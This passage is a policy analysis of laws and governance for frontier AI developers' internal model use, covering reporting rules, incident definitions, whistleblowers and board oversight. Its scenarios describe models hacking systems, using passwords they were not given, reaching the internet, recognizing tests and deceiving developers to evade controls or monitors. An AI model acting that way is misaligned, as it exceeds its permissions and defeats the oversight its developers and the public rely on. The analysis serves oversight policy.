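But Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and nobody had published the bill's text by September 14, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The reported terms refer to designing products and blocking releases. If the final wording does the same, a developer could argue that the duty does not cover a model it uses only internally.

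The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with biological weapons. Developers might then have had a single vague federal duty instead of detailed state ones. That could still have been worthwhile if the commerce secretary used the power to demand proof, but a less interested secretary could have required almost nothing of developers.

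President Trump said that existing powers were adequate. The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bill before the November election. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

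### Letting the government set the standard

Under ARI's blueprint, each covered developer would still write and publish its own framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for it. The framework would have to address five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; hacking; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are good enough. It would also state which results would make it act and when it would notify the authorities.

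Government examiners would then check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with the first check but never with the second, which it considers a public policy decision.

The blueprint defines deployment to include internal use. It would also require each framework to state when the developer must stop developing or deploying a model. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they resolved the dispute. This rule is much stronger than anything in the state laws, because the developer must stop work while a safeguard's adequacy is in doubt. It could also be abused, since an examiner with a weak objection could hold up a model for weeks.

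In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The blueprint has much more detail on who should write those standards than on what they should contain. For example, it doesn't define an unacceptable level of help with a biological weapon.

### Whether fixed standards would come too early

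Opponents of government standards argue that the science isn't ready. Models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so if a regulator required a particular test today, unsafe models might be able to pass it in a year. Companies would still have to spend money on that test and might neglect better ones.

California's experience with SB 1047 gives this argument some support. Critics warned that the bill's fixed compute threshold could become obsolete (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They were objecting to the bill's scope, but a fixed limit on a model's abilities could become obsolete in the same way. Governor Newsom also objected in his veto message that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, as quoted by Kiowa County Press. Afterwards, according to Carnegie Endowment, state legislators moved from liability toward transparency.

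ARI proposes updating the standards on a fixed cycle, using research, government analysis and examiners' findings. The blueprint does not give the length of the cycle. If it were a year, a company that used each model internally for 70 days before release could deploy five models internally, one after another, under the same standards.

ARI would also prevent the regulator from lowering the level of safety between cycles, although it could relax technical requirements that better methods had made unnecessary. This would stop companies from going back on safety commitments, as they have done with voluntary ones. But if the regulator set the level too high, it would find the mistake hard to correct. The regulator could also make a stronger safeguard compulsory once a developer had demonstrated it, so some companies might keep their best safety work secret, while others might promote theirs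 to raise their rivals' costs.

The objection is strongest against precise limits on dangerous capabilities and weakest against basic precautions, such as isolating test environments, logging what a model does and controlling who can copy its weights. Legislators could make these precautions compulsory now and use a duty of reasonable care for risks that nobody can yet measure. Exactly what that duty requires would remain uncertain until regulators or courts had decided some cases.

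### Developer A on day 20

Suppose that on day 20 of internal deployment, a test shows that Developer A's model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Hundreds of engineers are using the model, which is connected to the internet. The company could move it to isolated computers while building safeguards. This would delay release by 15 days and cost $150 million.

A's legal duty depends partly on what A wrote beforehand. The table compares a framework in which A promises to isolate a model at this level with one in which A promises only "appropriate measures".

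| Duty | If A promised isolation | If A promised "appropriate measures" |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a framework** | No change | No change |
| **Follow the framework** | A must isolate the model, unless it changes the framework | Probably no change |
| **Take reasonable care** | A must isolate the model if the risk is high enough; its own promise is evidence against it | A must isolate the model if the risk is high enough |
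| **Meet a government standard that requires isolation** | A must isolate the model | A must isolate the model |

The duty to follow a framework works well against the first version of A. If engineers still have the model online on day 21, the access logs prove the breach. A could try to avoid a breach by amending its framework on day 20, but it would then have to publish the new version and its reasons by day 50. That is 20 days before the original release date, which leaves critics time to embarrass A.

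Under a duty of reasonable care, A has to estimate the danger. Suppose the worst realistic accident would cost $100 billion. Isolation is worth $150 million if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than 0.15 percentage points. If A's engineers think isolation would lower the chance by 0.5 points, the expected saving is $500 million and A should isolate the model. If they think the reduction would be only 0.05 points, the expected saving is $50 million and A could defend keeping the model online. A court might be skeptical of the lower estimate, since several developers' models broke into real systems in 2026.

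A government standard would settle the matter without this calculation, but only if it covered hacking, as ARI's would. A standard limited to biological weapons would not change A's decision.

If A had signed the European Code and planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have to find the risk acceptable before continuing to use the model. Loose criteria might let A reach that conclusion, though the Commission could later reject those criteria. If A operates only in the United States and has the vaguer framework, it can probably leave the model online on day 21 without breaking any of the three state laws.

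## Getting reports out while development is under way

An official who first hears about a model on its release date may still be able to delay the release, but by then the model may have had access to the company's code for months and helped train its successor, or someone may have copied its weights. Officials also can't check whether a company is following its framework if they don't know which models it is using.

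A developer can tell the authorities that it is starting a large training run, summarize the risks of internal use every few months, report incidents, or write a full risk report arguing that a model is safe to use. Employees can also go to the authorities themselves.

### Notice of large training runs

The United States briefly required companies to report to the government on AI models during development. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defense, to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly,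 but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

California and New York later adopted the same threshold, but neither requires developers to give notice of a particular run. A large developer renews its New York statement of owners and contacts only every two years, so Developer A could start several runs without updating the statement. But Davis Polk notes that the state's financial regulator can require additional information, so the regulator could perhaps ask about planned runs without a new law.

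The EU's two-week notification is therefore the main surviving duty of this kind. It places little burden on the developer and gives officials time to prepare, but they learn almost nothing about what the model will be able to do. The notice could also reveal a company's plans to competitors long before release, which is a good reason to keep it confidential.

### Regular summaries of internal risk

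Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing, according to AGORA's copy of the law.

New York's law has almost the same wording, but the State Senate's text requires the regulator to agree to any other schedule. The two states also differ on who may read the summaries. New York's regulator can pass them to other government bodies. California's law expressly lets officials share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Staff at California's Office of Emergency Services can read the summaries only if they have a specific need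 to know.

The summaries are kept secret because they might describe weaknesses that a thief could use. But this means that only a few people, at an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, can spot a bad summary.

The EU Code of Practice requires more detail. In its model report, a signatory must tell the European AI Office how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe its security measures and justify in detail its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The weakness is that the timing of the full report is tied to placing the model on the market.

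### How to argue that an internal model is safe

None of these rules gives much detail on what makes a good report on internal use. Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide in April 2026 that is meant to satisfy all three. They ask the developer to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. The safety case should examine the means, motive and opportunity of both misbehaving models and rogue employees.

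| | A model acting on its own | An employee misusing a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | How well it can hack, do AI research, and recognize when it is being tested | How much more it helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do |
| **Motive** | What it does when it appears to be unmonitored, and any misbehavior during real work | Background checks, past security violations and the process for handling suspicious behavior |
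| **Opportunity** | Its permissions, and how reliably monitors catch harmful actions | How many people can use the model, copy its weights or run a version with reduced safety filters |

Some of these arguments will stay valid longer than others. A developer can say today that its model isn't capable of sabotage, but that will stop being true as models improve. An argument from opportunity depends on controls that a capable model might learn to get around, so the developer needs to keep testing those controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is very hard to measure because models sometimes behave well only when they think someone is testing them.

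Under the guide, a developer should report when it starts using a system riskier than anything it has released. The system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes its intentions harder to check. If the change undermines the previous safety case, the developer should send an update within 14 days. A serious and unexpected incident should also prompt a new safety case. Adding one tool usually would not, but many small changes can add up, so the guide includes a quarterly report as a backstop.

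A report should include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain any missing evidence. Details of how the company guards against its own staff go into a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them.

A more debatable part of the guide requires a developer to argue only that its internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This is sensible if public models are reasonably safe. But if several companies release dangerous models, the baseline risk rises and a dangerous internal model becomes easier to justify.

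### What disclosure could cost

Charnock and colleagues ask what could go wrong if the developer disclosed the information an outsider would want. They sort this information into four categories.

| Information | Example | Danger of disclosing it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How far internal models are ahead of public ones | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Publish rough figures, or delay publication |
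| **Usage** | Which tasks models do, and for how long without human direction | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Publish a general description and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| **Safety mitigations** | Which monitors are running, and how the company tested them | Shows attackers, or a misbehaving model, what to avoid | Share sensitive details only through secure channels |
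| **Governance** | Who has access, which uses are banned and how the company handles incidents | Embarrasses the company, and may give rivals with equally weak rules an excuse | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

Benchmarks are expensive to run, so Charnock and colleagues would require new scores only after a major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

The most worrying danger is that a company required to disclose whatever it finds may stop looking closely at itself. Confidential reports only reduce this danger, because the regulator can still act on a bad finding. Confidentiality also removes some of the public pressure that makes disclosure useful.

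The two papers differ on which models to cover. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on systems riskier than anything the company has released. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can use it too. Suppose Developer A lets its public model rewrite the code for the company's next training run. The model hasn't changed, but it could now do much more harm. The broader definition handles this case better, though it means more paperwork.

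If a company can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four subjects: the bad behavior the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, which safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

### A quarterly report for Developer A

Suppose Developer A has to report on day 40 of internal deployment. The table compares a useful report with one that is true but gives the regulator very little information. All the figures are invented.

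| Part of the report | Useful entry | True but uninformative entry |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Models in use** | One unreleased model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations; 600 engineers use it, and 12 can use a version without safety filters | We use several models internally |
| **2. Changes since the last report** | On day 20 the model broke into well-defended test systems without help; we isolated it on day 21 | We continued to test our models |
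| **3. Behavior** | It tried to use passwords it had not been given in 3 of 2,000 tests | The model usually follows instructions |
| **4. Monitoring** | Monitors catch 98% of planted harmful actions and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones; staff read a tenth of the alarms | Our monitors catch 98% of planted harmful actions |
| **5. Research automation** | AI agents used 60% of research computing power; experts reviewed 30% of changes to training code | People remain in charge of our research |
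| **6. Incidents** | The model reached an outside website twice; nobody was hurt | No critical safety incidents occurred |
| **7. Case against our conclusion** | The model may have recognized some tests, so its real behavior could be worse | No test is perfect |
| **Confidential annex** | Who can copy the weights, and how we would catch them | We take security seriously |

The monitoring entry can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the model takes 10 million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. The monitors flag 980 of these, but they also flag 1% of the harmless actions, which is about 100,000 false alarms. If staff have time to read only 10,000 of the roughly 101,000 alarms, chosen at random, they will find about 97 of the harmful actions. The company can truthfully report that its monitors catch 98% of harmful actions, even though its staff find fewer than 10% of them.

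SB 53 and New York's law both prohibit false and materially misleading statements, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The monitoring claim might violate this prohibition. The statement "No critical safety incidents occurred" probably wouldn't, because the laws define such incidents very narrowly.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify these reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record could be used against them later. But the record can be used that way only if the facts come out. ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Examiners inside the company could check its reports against its logs.

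### What a three-month cycle can miss

Developer A was lucky that its report fell on day 40. If it had reported the day before internal deployment began, its next report would have been due about 90 days later, roughly three weeks after release.

If a 70-day deployment starts at a random point in a 90-day cycle, the chance that no report falls within it is 20 in 90, or 22%. A report that does may still come too soon. If A reports on day 10, that report will miss the hacking result, which arrives on day 20, and the next one isn't due until day 100. Only a report between days 20 and 70 could include the result before release, and the chance of that is 50 in 90, or 56%.

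Quarterly reports are more likely to miss shorter internal deployments. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after an early version became available internally, and a quarterly reporting date has only a 47% chance of falling within a period that long. A company that can set its own reporting schedule, as in California, might also choose convenient dates.

SB 53 mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but it isn't clear whether this means updates to the risk summary or just to the schedule. Under the 14-day rule that Delaney and colleagues propose, officials would hear about A's hacking result by day 34, more than a month before release. But the company decides whether its safety case still holds, and Charnock and colleagues warn that frequent triggers could lead to rushed reports. A fixed date is easier to enforce, so it makes sense to require both fixed-date reports and the 14-day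 rule.

### Faster notice of automated research

ARI's blueprint for federal law would require both scheduled and event-triggered reports, but only on how far a frontier developer has automated its own research. The developer would file figures every quarter and, if it discovered a material change between filings, report it within four business days. The proposal borrows from the rules for public companies, which file quarterly accounts and report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission within days.

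ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up every other risk and advance faster than the regulator is scheduled to update its standards. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so the figures become harder to collect just as they become more important. Companies hold most of the evidence on whether AI can keep improving itself or will soon stall, and they have reasons to keep it private.

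The filings would rely on things an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person examined. Companies' own estimates of how many researchers the AI replaced would only supplement these measures. ARI also wants to know whether the human review is meaningful. A reviewer who approves 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, so a company could truthfully report that people had reviewed every change even if nobody had understood most of them.

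Most of the contents would be confidential, and public summaries would cover only safety, testing and oversight. ARI would not let the government penalize a company just for a truthful disclosure. This would encourage honesty to a limited extent, because a filing could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting duties.

The blueprint leaves much of the detail to later rules, and "material" will be hard to define. If the share of research computing power used by autonomous agents rose from 40% to 45% in a week, one company might report it and another might wait for the quarterly filing. The four-day rule might also not cover A's hacking result, because a model can become much better at hacking without changing how the company does research.

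### Incidents that nobody has to report

AEI notes that all three state frontier laws cover incident reporting. The table compares the incident-reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU with the deadlines for the other reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large training run** | No notice | No notice of individual runs | European Commission, within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or knowing the run will |
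| **Risk from internal use** | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Department of Financial Services, every three months or on an agreed schedule | AI Office, as part of the model report |
| **Serious incident** | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that it happened | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
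| **Imminent danger of death or serious injury** | Police or another suitable authority, within 24 hours | The same | No separate 24-hour rule |

New York's deadline looks much stricter than California's, but both states use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four situations:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
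- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If a foreign government copied the weights of Developer A's unreleased model, A would probably not have to report the theft under either law until the theft had hurt someone, and by then the report would be of little use.

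The break-ins of 2026 also seem to fall outside the definition. Nobody died or was reported injured, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, who sponsored both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called the narrower approach a mistake.

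Even a broader definition might not have brought a report in time. OpenAI's model reached the internet on September 20, and the company resumed training on October 1. A 15-day reporting deadline would not have expired until October 5. New York's 72-hour deadline would have given officials about a week to ask questions before training resumed.

Both deadlines also depend on the company noticing what happened. Anthropic did not confirm its January incident until August, so even a 72-hour deadline would have started running seven months late. Requiring companies to search their logs regularly would help more than shortening the deadline.

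A narrow definition helps regulators by limiting the number of reports. If companies had to report every strange action by every model, a small state office might receive thousands and miss the important ones. But lawmakers could add theft of weights and unauthorized access to outside systems to the definition without overwhelming the office, since both should be rare and serious.

### Employees who report a danger

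When a company leaves something out of its reports, an employee may be the only person able to correct them. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law. It also protects employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

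A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Its directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, except for anyone a report accuses. If the company punishes an employee, the employee must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This is a strong protection, because employers can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

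The whistleblower protections in California's AI law apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Suppose an ordinary software engineer at Developer A sees the model using passwords it shouldn't have. If A has broken SB 53, such as by sending the state a misleading summary, California's general whistleblower law can still protect the engineer. If A has followed a weak framework and broken no law, the engineer may have no protection, however dangerous the situation is. A safety researcher who reported the same thing would be better protected. This gap is serious because engineers are often the first to see how a model behaves at work.

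Davis Polk points out that New York's act, unlike the California and Illinois laws, has no whistleblower protections of its own. ARI would include them in federal law.

### California's first year

Before SB 53 took effect, only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford University group regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). The transparency scores the group gave companies had also fallen on average over the previous year.

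It is still hard to tell how much the law has changed. The November 2026 Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that the government can check. They call it a critical first step but conclude that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, so the study had access to experience in both industry and government but isn't entirely independent of either.

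*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) describes a September order that revived parts of SB 1047 after the summer's incidents. On November 18, California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) reported in December that the state's lawmakers also want to require companies to report when they lose control of AI agents.

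The first official figures should arrive by January 1, 2027. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives that date for the agency's first report to the legislature on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must report on employees' disclosures by the same day. Both reports will contain only anonymized totals, and neither has to cover the quarterly summaries of internal risk. If the agency reports no critical safety incidents for 2026, that could mean only that the year's break-ins didn't meet the definition.

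## Putting responsibility on boards, safety officers and internal reviewers

A quarterly report can contain only what someone inside the company noticed and was willing to write down. Legislators can therefore also require developers to employ people whose job is to notice problems, and can give them power over decisions that managers would rather make alone. OpenAI already has a Safety Advisory Group, and the companies that signed the Joint Commitment have promised internal monitoring teams, but a company that sets up a team voluntarily can also ignore or close it.

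### Four internal safeguards and the powers they need

Directors normally supervise the chief executive and leave technical choices to staff. A law could reserve a few decisions for a committee of the board, such as starting a training run above a certain size, giving all staff access to an unreleased model, or letting a model work on its successor with little human review. The committee would need the power to refuse. It would also need its own access to test results and staff, because directors who see only the chief executive's slides will usually approve what the chief executive recommends. The list of reserved decisions has to be short, because part-time directors who had to approve every model snapshot would soon approve them in batches.

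A safety officer works full time and can act between board meetings. On day 20, when Developer A's model broke into well-defended test systems, an officer with the right powers could have taken it offline that afternoon and told the board committee that evening. The officer would need access to the company's logs, authority to suspend a model's internal use for a few days, and a direct line to the board so that the chief executive can't soften or withhold the message.

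Internal auditors check afterwards whether people did what the company promised in its framework, but an audit doesn't stop anything by itself. The auditors might pick 50 occasions when engineers gave a model new permissions and compare the access logs with the approvals. They shouldn't test controls that they designed themselves. They can do such checks every month, whereas the outside audits that Illinois will require are annual.

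A research review committee approves risky experiments before they start, as university ethics committees do. At an AI developer, it might review plans to train a deliberately deceptive model or to run thousands of agents with little supervision. It needs the power to reject a plan or attach conditions, and at least one member from outside the team proposing the work. Before Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, a reviewer might have asked who had confirmed that the test machines were offline, though this would have helped only if someone had then checked.

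### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

California, New York and Illinois require a large developer's framework to describe its internal governance, but they leave the design to the company. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Commitment 8, in the unofficial full text published by Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, asks signatories to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
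- **Ownership.** The executives who run risky work, such as the head of research, manage the risks it creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and has charge of risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the safeguards are adequate, with help from outsiders where appropriate.

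A company that does all this, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the measure on responsibilities. It can also choose a different arrangement and defend it.

Having different people own a risk and monitor it is the most useful part. A head of research who also assessed the danger of the company's next model would have an obvious reason to judge that danger acceptable.

The Code also calls for the company's management bodies to oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power can matter a great deal because safety testers need the same chips as researchers. Suppose Developer A has 100,000 chips, and a full set of tests on its model takes 20,000 chip-days. The tests would take 20 days with 1% of the chips and four days with 5%. The Code requires "appropriate" resources but gives no figure.

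Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include surveying staff anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The Code gives the risk officer no express veto over the company's decision to accept a risk, and an officer who disagrees with that decision has no guaranteed route to the board. The Code's example about retaliation protects someone who informs the authorities, but it doesn't mention an officer who only objects to the chief executive.

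### Why employees might do this well or badly

Employees can see a decision while it is being made. Kwon and Casper describe internal AI systems that call on other systems, change the code those systems depend on and launch training runs that alter later models. They argue that no single checkpoint, such as a review of outputs or a periodic audit, can capture the combined risk. Someone who works with the systems every day is more likely to notice that two permissions that are harmless separately are dangerous together.

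Employees also have technical knowledge that governments struggle to recruit for, and they can move quickly. When OpenAI's model reached the internet in September 2026, staff were looking into it within minutes. Outside officials couldn't count on responding that fast. But noticing quickly wasn't enough, because staff took much longer to end the job.

One objection is that the company pays its own reviewers. Suppose Developer A's safety officer holds $5 million in company shares and would forfeit $4 million of them on leaving. If the officer delays a release and the share price falls by 2%, the officer loses $100,000. If the chief executive responds by dismissing the officer, the officer loses $4 million and a salary. A ban on owning shares would therefore address the smaller problem, which is the officer's exposure to the share price.

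Managers can also overrule reviewers without dismissing them, or give them too much paperwork to review properly. A committee that must sign 300 approvals a month will sign them without careful review, and the company may later use the signatures to argue that it took care. Reviewers may also share their colleagues' mistakes. If everyone at the company wrongly believes that a test environment is offline, protecting reviewers' pay won't correct that belief.

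Based partly on the history of consumer products and energy, Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining industry's expertise with strong independent verification of its safety claims. On that view, internal reviewers are worth having but shouldn't be the only check. The record of similar arrangements mostly supports this.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, so investors had no vote. The board's announcement accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can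 veto*. The board reinstated Altman within days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed by Gioino, thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He compares them with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever allowed to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the company's agreement with its Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights.

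The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman is a poor test of safety oversight in one respect, because the law firm WilmerHale found that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A committee of the new board had hired WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI says the firm examined more than 30,000 documents. Fortune (2024) reported that WilmerHale also concluded that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had not realized they would destabilize the company.

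OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed, but it didn't help them because the staff could leave and had money at stake in a pending sale of their shares. A statute that gave the board more authority over the chief executive would have changed nothing. A narrower power to delay a release might work better. Few engineers would resign because a committee delayed one model by three weeks, and OpenAI's safety committee has since requested two delays without a comparable revolt.

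The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If the law had required a committee to approve certain releases, the directors would at least have heard about them in advance.

OpenAI's present arrangement has more legal backing. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions, some of which are recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. Another condition, which Not For Private Gain considers the most important, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard stockholders' financial interests when they make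 decisions about safety and security.

These conditions do less to make the Foundation independent. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. In June 2026, Gioino reported that nearly every Foundation director sat on both boards. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for details on how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Fried said he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked to change the agreement should its structure hinder a stock market listing.

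### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its own oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October before a planned public sale of shares. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

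Shareholders therefore can't vote for faster releases. But the trustees have little direct control over any particular model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a training run, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and the new directors would have to overrule the chief executive. This could easily take longer than a 70-day internal deployment.

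The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

A single vacancy can weaken the trust further. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority, but by October they no longer did. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes Anthropic's charter before the listing, counts seven board seats, four of which the trust could fill. One of the four was empty, so the board had three trust appointees and three other directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

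It also matters who can overrule the trustees. Under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls this "a kind of failsafe". Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust together. Fried, speaking before the filing became public, called the investors' power to overrule the trustees healthy, because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. But in a dispute over a risky model, the founders and employees may well be the people the trust is trying to restrain. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

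The trust also owes the public no duty that a regulator could enforce. Anthropic chose the terms, and the trust agreement is not public. Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against the company's stated mission, but only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue them for failing to. For a listed company, that means at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Other founders have shown little interest in copying the trust. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start AI companies, did not adopt a guardian structure.

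### Ethics and biosafety committees

Universities have much longer experience with internal review. US federal rules require an institutional review board to approve most federally funded research on people. The board must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and a member can't vote on a project in which they have a conflicting interest. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. An AI law could easily copy this last rule, allowing a chief executive to be more cautious than the review committee but not less.

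The boards' record is mixed. In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators found that the university's boards had not individually discussed most proposals at their meetings. The government briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people.

Some institutions pay a commercial board to do the review. In 2009, congressional investigators made up a medical device company and sent three such boards a plan to test a surgical gel on patients. Two boards rejected the plan and one approved it. A company that can choose its reviewer may be able to find one that will approve its plan.

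Nobody has good figures on how much harm review boards prevent. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of the boards in 2011 and concluded that researchers still needed to find out how well they protect participants. When a study causes no harm, it is hard to know whether it would have caused harm without review, and the same would be true of an AI training run.

Biosafety committees are a closer match for AI research because they deal with danger to people outside the experiment. An institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health for work with recombinant DNA must have a committee of at least five members, two of them unaffiliated with it. Some experiments can't begin without the committee's approval.

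But a committee doesn't guarantee that the institution will report its accidents. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory that studied potential biological weapons. The law required the university to report the infection, but it didn't. A small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered it the following year through public records requests, which a private AI developer doesn't have to answer. The government then suspended the university's work on such agents, and the university paid a $1 million fine.

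### China's ethics review rules

Since December 2023, China has legally required universities, companies and other organizations to set up an ethics review committee if their work in AI, medicine or the life sciences touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, some from outside the organization, and the organization must fund it and protect its independence. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.

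Some projects also need a second review by experts the authorities convene. These include algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. The organization must register the committee on a national platform and report on its work each year.

This law applies at the development stage, since the duty covers research that may never become a product. Its list of sensitive work reflects the Chinese government's concern about public opinion as much as its concern about accidents. There is little public evidence of committees stopping frontier AI work. An earlier scandal also shows that people can get around a committee by not showing it their experiments. He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, had used forged ethics approval documents.

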